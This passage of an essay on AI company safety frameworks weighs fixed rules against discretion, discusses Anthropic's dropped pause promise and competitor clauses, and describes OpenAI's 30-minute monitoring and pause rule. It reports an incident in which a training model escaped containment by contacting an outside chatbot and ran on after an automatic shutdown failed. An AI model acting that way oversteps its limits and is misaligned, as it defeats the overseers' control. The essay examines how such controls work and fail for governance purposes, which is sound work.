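Marshall's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy, a deputy director there, said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. The Thiokol team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they were persuading no one. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then called for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

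Lund and Boisjoly testified that the burden of proof had switched that evening. Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. This time the engineers felt they had to show that the seals would fail, and Lund said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The same switch would let the imaginary company release its model because nobody had proved that an attacker who got past the filter could then build a weapon.

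Thiokol also had reasons to please NASA, its customer. In a teaching case that uses Boisjoly's account, the Online Ethics Center suggests that the managers feared Thiokol would lose its position as sole booster contractor. But Mason told the Commission's staff that NASA's comments had not made much difference to him.

The engineers had drawn up the 53°F limit that same day, so the managers were not overriding a written launch rule. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that some booster equipment, such as the recovery batteries, had low-temperature limits. But another NASA witness testified that he had no temperature requirement for the area of the boosters where the low readings came from, and a commissioner suggested to him that this was why he had not reported them.

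NASA did have a formal constraint concerning the seals, imposed in July 1985 after a primary seal had failed on an earlier flight. Mulloy could both impose and waive the constraint, and he waived it six times in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had first failed to recognize the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as "an acceptable flight risk".

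The engineers' evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern. NASA officials said they had rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

The case also only partly supports rules. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, so better-informed discretion might have prevented the launch. William Lucas, the head of Marshall, said that the reporting chain did not require him to pass on Thiokol's concerns, an example of procedure doing harm. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. A single disaster also can't show how often people reverse a decision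 at the last minute and turn out to be right.

### When a rule does better than a reviewer

Suppose a filter has missed its threshold. Delaying the model's release would cost $200 million, and releasing it now would cause an expected harm of $300 million, so the company should wait. But pressure leads the reviewer to halve the estimate of harm to $150 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so the company releases the model. A rule requiring a halt would have saved $100 million in expectation.

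In the reverse case, the filter misses its threshold by the same margin, but the reviewer knows that the expected harm is only 100, perhaps because the company has since blocked the trick that most of the successful attackers used. The rule still requires a halt, so the company gives up 200 to avoid a harm of 100, a net loss of 100.

| True expected harm | Cost under a rule to halt | Cost with an unbiased reviewer | Cost with a reviewer who halves the harm |
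|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 200 (halts) | 300 (releases) |
| 100 | 200 | 100 (releases) | 100 (releases) |

If the two cases are equally common, the average loss is 200 under the rule, 150 with the unbiased reviewer and 200 with the biased one. The biased reviewer releases the model every time, and so does no better than the rule despite knowing more. A milder bias would do no damage here, because a reviewer who understated the harm by less than a third would still estimate the 300 at more than 200 and choose correctly in both cases.

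To generalize, let H be the expected harm given everything the reviewer knows, and let D be the cost of delay. A biased reviewer sees only bH, where b is between 0 and 1, and releases the model if bH < D, which is the same as H < D/b. The rule costs D every time. Averaged over all the cases in which a safeguard misses its threshold, the advantage of discretion over the rule is

E[(D − H) · 1(H < D)] − E[(H − D) · 1(D < H < D/b)],

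where E is the average and 1(…) equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The term before the minus sign is the value of the reviewer's information, which comes from releasing models that the rule would have held back for no good reason. The term after it is the cost of the bias, which comes from releasing models that really were too dangerous. Discretion does better when the information is worth more than the bias costs.

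Information can save at most D in any one case, because the best possible outcome is a release that does no harm, but the loss from bias has no such limit. A reviewer who counts only a tenth of the harm would release a model with an expected harm of 1,900 to avoid a loss of 200 from delay. This favors rules for the kinds of disaster that safety frameworks cover, at least while delays are short. If a halt would last for years, D is much larger, and it becomes more valuable to have someone who can tell a harmless miss from a dangerous one.

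A delay costs the company money, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from an unsafe deployment. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore act like a reviewer with a low b, even if nobody was under pressure.

### Why an unbiased decision-maker may still need a rule

If bias were the only problem, the company could look for better reviewers. A wise and honest reviewer can halt whenever a rule would have required it, so it is hard to see what the rule adds. Economists once had the same difficulty with rules for central banks. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion appeared to dominate rules until 1977, because a policymaker could always choose any policy a rule would have prescribed.

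This argument leaves out a result from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They defined discretion as choosing the best action given the current situation, and showed that it generally fails to give the best result, even if the policymaker has the right goals and knows the effects of every action. This happens because people act today based on what they expect the policymaker to do later.

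The simplest example in Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If rational people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. Each of the government's decisions makes sense at the time, but everyone would have been better off if it had been able to refuse.

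The mathematics takes two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions that people make, and S the social objective. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on both policies, through a function X₁(π₁, π₂), and x₂ is a function X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When the second period arrives, x₁ is already fixed, and a policymaker with discretion chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

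The best plan from the beginning satisfies a different condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decisions of people who anticipated it. A policymaker who decides in the second period leaves it out because those decisions have already been made. The two conditions agree only if the later policy does not affect earlier decisions, or if those decisions do not affect S.

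For an AI company, the later policy is the decision to release, and the earlier decision might be how much work the product team puts into the filter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delay costs 200, that the expected harm from a weak filter is 120, and that spending 50 on the filter before the test would remove nearly all of that harm. An unbiased reviewer who sees a weak filter will correctly release the model, because 120 is less than 200. The product team foresees this and doesn't spend the 50, so the total expected loss is 120. If the team believes that a failed test will certainly stop the launch, it spends the 50, and the total expected loss is about 50.

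The rule gives a better result here even when no one's judgment is biased, but only if the team believes the company will enforce it. The company will be tempted to undermine that belief. If the team neglects the filter anyway, enforcing the rule costs 200 and making an exception costs 120. The exception is cheaper that day, but the team will then expect another. The rule also depends on the team being able to fix the filter. If no amount of work would get it to 99%, the threat of a halt improves nothing and the company only pays for the delay.

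Kydland and Prescott argued that even policymakers who are not "stupid or evil" should lose their discretion. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) notes that their result holds even in a society of identical households, where neither a greedy despot nor a clash of goals can explain it. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics judged that many policy decisions face the problem they identified. Applying their result to an AI company is an analogy. They assumed an agreed social objective, which a company under commercial pressure may not share, so the company may have both this problem and goals that conflict with society's.

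Kydland and Prescott also wrote that rules should preferably be simple, so that deviations are obvious, and that institutions could make them slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years. An AI company could hardly wait that long, but a rule that its leaders can amend on the morning of a launch will not change what the product team expects.

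### The case for judgment

A rule can be no more reliable than the test that triggers it, and tests of AI safeguards are still new. The imaginary company chose 99% using a risk model that included a guess, and measured the filter with 200 attacks. If it later learns that its red team used unrealistic methods, applying the 99% threshold strictly would mean relying on its least informed estimate.

Google DeepMind relied on this kind of argument for its first framework, in May 2024. The company planned to decide on its response after a model reached an evaluation threshold, based on the results. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, objected that this left the company with no advance commitments on safety practices, and noted that the document often used "aim" but never "commit". A DeepMind employee replied that the company preferred to try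 the framework out for a while, since the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to evolve. This is a reasonable defense of a first draft, but it gets weaker each time the company goes through the process. Stein-Perlman suggested that companies make hard commitments and separately describe what they expect to do, so that they can share tentative plans without presenting them as promises.

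Rules also apply in situations that their writers did not foresee. Suppose a released model has a filter that stops 90% of attackers, and the company builds a replacement that stops 96%. A rule against releasing anything below 99% would keep the worse filter in use. A careful writer could add an exception for replacements, but nobody can anticipate every such case.

A more troubling argument is that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues report this view and cite version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally and explained its reasoning at length. In the invented case, if finding that the model has reached the capability threshold automatically triggers a long halt, the biologists assessing it are under great pressure to say that it has not. Without the automatic halt, they can report what they believe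 and let others argue about whether to stop.

On this view, a rule moves the bias from the decision to the measurement, which may be worse. If a company records that its filter stops only 96% of attackers and releases the model anyway, its board or a regulator can challenge the decision, but they would see nothing wrong in the record if the company had persuaded itself that the model was never dangerous.

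This is probably the best argument against rigid rules, but it does not show that discretion produces honest measurements. A low score is embarrassing under either system if the company wants to launch, and the paperwork for the Challenger flight omitted the O-ring problems even though Mulloy could waive the constraint at will. Staff also have much less reason to shade a result that delays the company by six weeks than one that stops it for years, and they have less opportunity if somebody outside the chain of command does the measuring.

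### Learning or accountability

How much this matters depends partly on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish two functions. One is to guide a company's internal learning by recording its current approach and helping it improve. Discretionary language and unfinished commitments may suit this function, since nobody yet knows which practices will work. The other is to create external accountability by giving regulators and the public specific promises to check, and for this function the same language is a defect.

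They take no position on which function frameworks should serve, but find that current ones look better suited to experimentation than to accountability. Lawmakers, however, are moving toward accountability. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat a company's framework as something that outsiders can hold it to.

The two functions, learning and accountability, conflict less if a company separates them in time. To learn, it needs the freedom to change tests and thresholds that turn out to be wrong. For outsiders to hold it to account, it must not change its planned response to a result once it knows that result. The imaginary company could be allowed to replace its 99% target and publish its reasons before it tests the next model, but not to replace the target in the week when the filter scores 96%.

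## Should a company halt when its competitors do not?

If the imaginary company keeps its model off the market because the filter stops only 96% of attackers, customers and attackers can both buy from a rival. If the rival's safeguards are worse, the halt costs the company money and may not protect anyone.

In February 2026 Anthropic accepted a version of this argument and dropped its promise to pause. Its reasons matter to other companies too, because many had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

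### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards lagged behind its models, but it included an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces that exception through later versions of the policy. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

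Apart from this exception, the policy was unusually specific about shortfalls. Version 2.1 (March 2025) required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make and use a biological weapon. ASL-3 safeguards protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by most attackers other than states that target the company. Version 2.2, released two months later, changed only a footnote about insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

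If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve an interim measure, provided it gave "the same level of assurance" as the missing safeguard. With a 96% filter, for example, they might have sent all biology questions to an older, less capable model. If several measures met this standard, Anthropic would pick the one that changed least for customers.

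If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, replace it with one below the capability threshold, and restore the original once it could meet the standard. This commitment covered models already in use, for which OpenAI promises only a review. Anthropic expected that such restrictions would "rarely be necessary".

The policy also provided for a pause in training, but only if security was weak; a bad filter alone would not trigger one. Anthropic would not train a model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

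The weak point was the standard, which required red teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. According to a footnote, any pass mark would depend on other factors, such as how quickly Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, so a filter that stopped 96% of attackers might have passed.

### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite, released on 24 February 2026, partly to the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But even an extensive laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. The company had hoped that other developers and governments would act when a model crossed a threshold, but an ambiguous result gave them little reason to, and by then the political climate favored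 competitiveness and growth.

The safeguards for the next levels also looked too difficult for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes its highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible" and says that meeting it will likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

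Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep at least the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it turned most of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped its promise to pause. In place of that promise, it now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic would still hold back, but under much narrower conditions. As Williams and Freund describe it, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because Anthropic's default is now the weaker level. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with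 a say in choosing directors, must approve the risk report if the company decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that others already create.

Williams and Freund also note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it kept. This gap seems more serious than the loss of the higher tiers. Anthropic has shown that it can build ASL-3 filters, so promising to withdraw a model when they fall short would not commit it to anything impossible, and competitors' behavior has little bearing on whether it could keep that promise.

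Later revisions have not restored the promise. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", but did not commit to doing so. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.3, effective 26 May, mainly revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It was the latest version in the log at the start of July 2026.

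### The case against stopping alone

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had earlier helped METR develop the idea of these policies and written the Carnegie Endowment primer, which suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals ignored the commitments.

Karnofsky and Anthropic argue that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most capable models. The careful ones will then have less chance to do safety research on those models and less influence on how others behave. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause would be wise in some circumstances, but that nobody can yet specify them in advance, so a rigid promise might force a company to stop at the wrong moment. An automatic pause that would harm the company may also give staff a reason not to report that a threshold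 has been reached.

This argument is much stronger against long halts than short ones. A promise to stop until the weights are safe from the most capable governments could mean stopping for years, which would almost certainly lose the company its position. The imaginary company needs about six weeks to repair its filter, and it can continue its safety research during that time because the research doesn't depend on selling the model. Lost revenue would leave less money for the next model, but this is a smaller harm than the one Karnofsky describes.

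Anthropic's staff and shareholders also gain if the company keeps deploying, so it is a poor judge of how much the world needs it to stay ahead of its competitors. The argument for continuing may still be right.

### How much risk does one company add?

People often defend a release by pointing out that a rival's model is worse protected. Suppose a rival of the imaginary company already sells an equally capable model behind a filter that stops 90% of attackers. If, as before, there is one serious attempt a year and anyone who gets through has a 10% chance of success, the yearly risk from the rival's model alone is 1%.

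If the company now releases its own model with the 96% filter, attackers can try both models. Assuming that beating one filter doesn't change the chance of beating the other, the share who get through at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.96), or 13.6%, and the yearly risk rises to 1.36%. The release adds 0.36 percentage points, which is more than three times what the company said it would tolerate. Without the rival, it would have added 0.4 points, so the rival's weak filter does little to justify the release.

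The defense works if the rival has no filter, because every attacker can already get help from the rival's model. It also works if everyone who can beat the company's 96% filter can beat the rival's 90% filter too, which is plausible when the same jailbreak works on many models. Showing that its filter is better is therefore not enough for a company that wants to rely on its rivals' weakness. It should also test whether attacks on their models work on its own.

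### Do competitors follow?

Halting alone could still be worthwhile if it led other companies to halt. Anthropic's example had some effect. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. But these steps were much less demanding than a long pause, so they are weak evidence that other companies would have copied a pause.

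Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted action on the shared problem. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He also thinks a company near the front is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. Neither side has much evidence, because no leading company has paused long enough to test these predictions.

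Shorter pauses offer limited evidence. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that he called the delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He still described stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

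Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at flagging misuse. If true, this would be a halt in deployment with something like a stated condition, but the claim needs a better source. Other companies kept releasing models. The post counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

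Rivals do seem to proceed when one company slows down, at least over a few weeks. There is less evidence so far that a company that slows down alone will suffer badly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although the company had been public for only eleven days and one day's price can move for many reasons. The delay was also partial, since smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A halt that kept a finished product from customers would probably hurt the company more.

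### The people who relied on the promise

Even if a lone pause is a bad idea, Anthropic had promised one, and people had acted on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collects their complaints. He gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the commitment, rather than quietly changing the policy just before a launch. He still thinks the company broke its promises, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

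Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy was binding. When someone complained earlier that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the pause commitment. Ruben Bloom, also of LessWrong, saw a pattern in such reassurances. He said people at Anthropic had assured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they pointed to the scaling policy instead.

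Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, suggested that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed the last charge because he saw the early commitments as a way to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. But he agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that the company and many employees had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism.

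Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that stopping would not have helped anyone. This is a better defense of the new policy than of the old promise, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and could have written then that it would pause only if they did too.

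Few of the critics want Anthropic to follow the old policy regardless of circumstances. Habryka considers that policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to face consequences for breaking its word. Almost nothing else enforces voluntary promises. If people stop objecting whenever a company has a good reason for changing its mind, its next promise will constrain it even less. Mowshowitz added that he would publicly say he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly set itself back by doing so. A six-week delay in pretraining may not meet those conditions.

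Williams and Freund were also negative at first and became more favorable. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They think the second would have tempted the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They prefer the third, since they had doubted that Anthropic would pause and they value the risk reports, which also cover models used only inside the company. But they worry that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that other companies will cite its decision to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing more.

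Besides their three options, Anthropic could have dropped the promise only for safeguards that no company can build alone, and kept a firm duty to halt for those it already knows how to build. Version 3.0 partly does this, since the ASL-3 protections remain unconditional, but Anthropic removed the sentence from which outsiders could have learned what happens if those protections fail.

### How competitor clauses can lower every standard

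Other companies, like Anthropic, have commitments that depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. A model reaches Meta's capability threshold only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally capable model could keep Meta's model below the threshold.

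Competitor clauses that can look reasonable individually may interact badly. In a hypothetical example, three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models and filters that stop 99% of attackers. Each has a clause that lets it match the weakest filter among its rivals. The yearly risk comes from the earlier risk model, in which attackers can try every filter and the filters fail independently.

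| What happens | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three meet the target | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.30% |
| Cedar releases a model with a weaker filter | 99% | 99% | 96% | 0.59% |
| Birch matches Cedar | 99% | 96% | 96% | 0.88% |
| Alder matches them both | 96% | 96% | 96% | 1.15% |

The risk almost quadruples, and Cedar's bad filter accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from Birch and Alder, which can both truthfully claim to be no worse than the competition. When Cedar's next filter stops only 90% of attackers, the other two can lower their standards to match it again.

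A requirement like OpenAI's, to keep safeguards stronger than the weaker rival's, slows this decline. If Birch settles at 97% and Alder at 98%, the yearly risk is 0.87%, still nearly three times the original level, and Cedar's next shortfall would let them go lower. OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would stop the decline at the second row of the table if the company applied it honestly. But "meaningfully" requires judgment, and each step in the table looks small compared with the existing risk.

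These clauses also require a company to know how good its rivals' safeguards are, which it usually doesn't. A company under pressure to launch may assume that a rival has weak safeguards because it hasn't disclosed them.

Fixed standards do penalize careful companies. If Alder and Birch stay at 99%, they pay for better filters and refuse more innocent questions, while Cedar sells a less restricted product. That is unfair, but the table shows that it keeps the yearly risk to the public at 0.59% instead of 1.15%. The remedy is to make Cedar meet the standard too, rather than let Alder and Birch abandon it.

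A clause can also raise standards. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. If Birch and Cedar had the same clause, Alder could raise everyone's standard by publishing convincing test results for its filter.

### Promises that depend on each other

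A company afraid of stopping alone can promise to stop if its rivals do. Whether this works depends on what each company would gain by breaking the agreement.

Suppose that two companies both have weak filters, and score each outcome by profit and safety together. Each company gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both release. If only one waits, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Let p be the chance that the other company waits. Waiting is worth 3p on average, and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so a company should wait if p is more than one half. Each company needs only enough evidence that the other will wait, which inspectors or shared test results could provide, so neither has to threaten the other.

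Suppose instead that releasing alone is worth 4, because the company that does so captures the other's customers. Releasing is then worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from halting. Trust therefore can't sustain the agreement, and the companies need a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it. Karnofsky thinks the actual situation may be worse, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and don't want a joint one. A conditional promise would not get such a company to halt, but a law might. For this reason, Amodei proposes legislation that would, among other things, block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

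Even the easier case becomes harder when a company has broken an earlier promise. If Anthropic now offered to halt whenever OpenAI did, OpenAI would have to estimate p for a company that had withdrawn its previous promise to halt.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI has been moving toward a joint commitment of this kind. In *our principles*, it expects periods in which it will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. On 21 September 2026, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it called for common measurements and international standards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers in a 22 November essay to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before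 they cross each threshold.

OpenAI published its fuller proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. It complains of making serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gives its September pause as an example that came "at a real competitive cost". It proposes limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI believes shared standards, including this one, would let development continue without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

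For the capability thresholds, OpenAI favors *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text that is N pieces long, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A lower perplexity is better. A number like this is less open to dispute than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", and OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure to encourage others to use it.

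Perplexity has problems as a common trigger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article based on TechCrunch reporting, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Two companies could therefore sincerely disagree about whether either had crossed the threshold.

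Perplexity also covers only the capability threshold. OpenAI has so far named monitoring as the subject of the matching safeguard threshold but has not set a minimum score. The proposal therefore would not settle what to do about a filter that stops 96% of attackers. It is mainly about when developers may build more capable models, and a company could meet the monitoring requirement and still release a model that helps too many people with weapons.

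OpenAI also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do, and it names no other company that has agreed to them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI did not promise to stop at a threshold if the other companies refuse to stop. Until it does, or the others agree to stop, a rival estimating p can rely only on OpenAI's past conduct.

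## What does a decision rule fixed in advance contain?

A company that wants its rivals, or its own product team, to believe it will halt deployment has to write down more than a threshold. Suppose it has promised only that its filter will stop 99% of attackers, and the filter stops 96%. A reviewer who wants to release the model anyway can still dispute the test, delay the decision, call a topic block good enough, or change the target.

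A decision rule states in advance what the company will do for each possible test result. A complete rule has ten parts: the measured quantity, the threshold, the evidence required, the default when evidence is missing or disputed, the person who certifies the result, the deadline, the permitted responses, the condition for resuming, the override procedure and the amendment procedure. If any part is missing, the reviewer has a way to release the model without breaking the rule.

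### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a rule with several of these parts, which the company applies to models in training and testing, not to releases. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for signs such as unauthorized access or data theft. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

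The rule applies to trial-and-error training and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. OpenAI also extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. These measures govern research and internal use and do not determine whether customers get a model.

The best feature of the rule is that the activity stops if the teams are still arguing after half an hour, without anyone having to prove that it is dangerous. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the Thiokol engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous.

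The rule, as published, has gaps. It uses "expected to", which is weaker than "must". OpenAI does not specify who decides if the three teams disagree, and the research team may well want its run to continue. OpenAI also does not specify what has to happen before a paused activity restarts.

A deadline also needs a working mechanism to enforce it. On 20 September a model in a restricted training environment found a way to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute limit applied to that alert, OpenAI missed it by about two hours. Someone should have been assigned to check that the run had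 stopped.

### The quantity, the threshold and the evidence

A decision rule should specify what to measure, so that the reviewer can't choose a measure after seeing the results. For example, a filter that stops 96% of attackers might block 99.5% of harmful requests, and the reviewer could report only the higher figure. The rule should also state whether account monitors count toward the threshold. They can, but the company should then test the filter and the monitors together on the same attackers.

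Without a threshold, the reviewer can call 96% sufficient, as OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" would allow. A threshold can also be a pass-or-fail result instead of a percentage. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, would have the company verify that thousands of hours of red teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak for its biological safeguards. An outsider could check whether the red team had found one.

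The threshold should include any safety margin. METR's template has margins for several kinds of uncertainty, including tests that miss some of what a model can do and safeguards that attackers may get around. If the company adds the margin only after the test, the reviewer can make it small enough for the result to pass.

The rule must also state what evidence counts, or the company can keep testing until the safeguard passes. Suppose the company requires a filter to stop 99% of attacks, but the filter really stops 98%, so it lets through twice as many as allowed. In a test of 200 attacks, it has about a 24% chance of scoring 99% or better by luck. If the company can run five such tests and report the best one, the chance rises to 74%. To prevent this, the rule should require the company to count every test and allow a retest only after the safeguard has been changed.

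Evidence also gets old. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers' methods can improve, so mitigations may need updating even if the model's capabilities do not change. The November 2025 version of METR's template requires a full reassessment of the most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace them within a month.

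### When nobody is sure

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It had not shown that Astra had these abilities, but it still tightened its monitoring of the model, so uncertainty about the capability was enough to trigger a duty. A decision rule with the same default for safeguards would treat a filter that had not been tested as if it had failed.

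Without a default, the reviewer can leave the question open. That does little harm if the model has not been released, but one already on sale will remain so until the reviewer decides. The default has to cover disputed results as well as missing ones. Otherwise the reviewer can delay the decision by finding a second expert who disagrees with the first.

If the rule does not name a certifier, the reviewer can pick the most accommodating qualified person. METR's template is strict about who certifies in one case: a governance board and a third-party organization should both approve a safety case before a company internally uses a model that can do substantial AI research.

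On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. These are good terms for a certifier, but the ones Mowshowitz quotes concern what Apollo may see and publish, and a certifier also needs the authority to withhold a certificate.

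The deadline matters mainly for released models, because before release the company can wait for the certificate. After release, customers and attackers can keep using the model during the review, which could go on indefinitely without a deadline. The deadline also needs a default, because a committee that must decide by a set date but is free to decide anything will probably approve the easiest option.

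### What the company may do, and when it may resume

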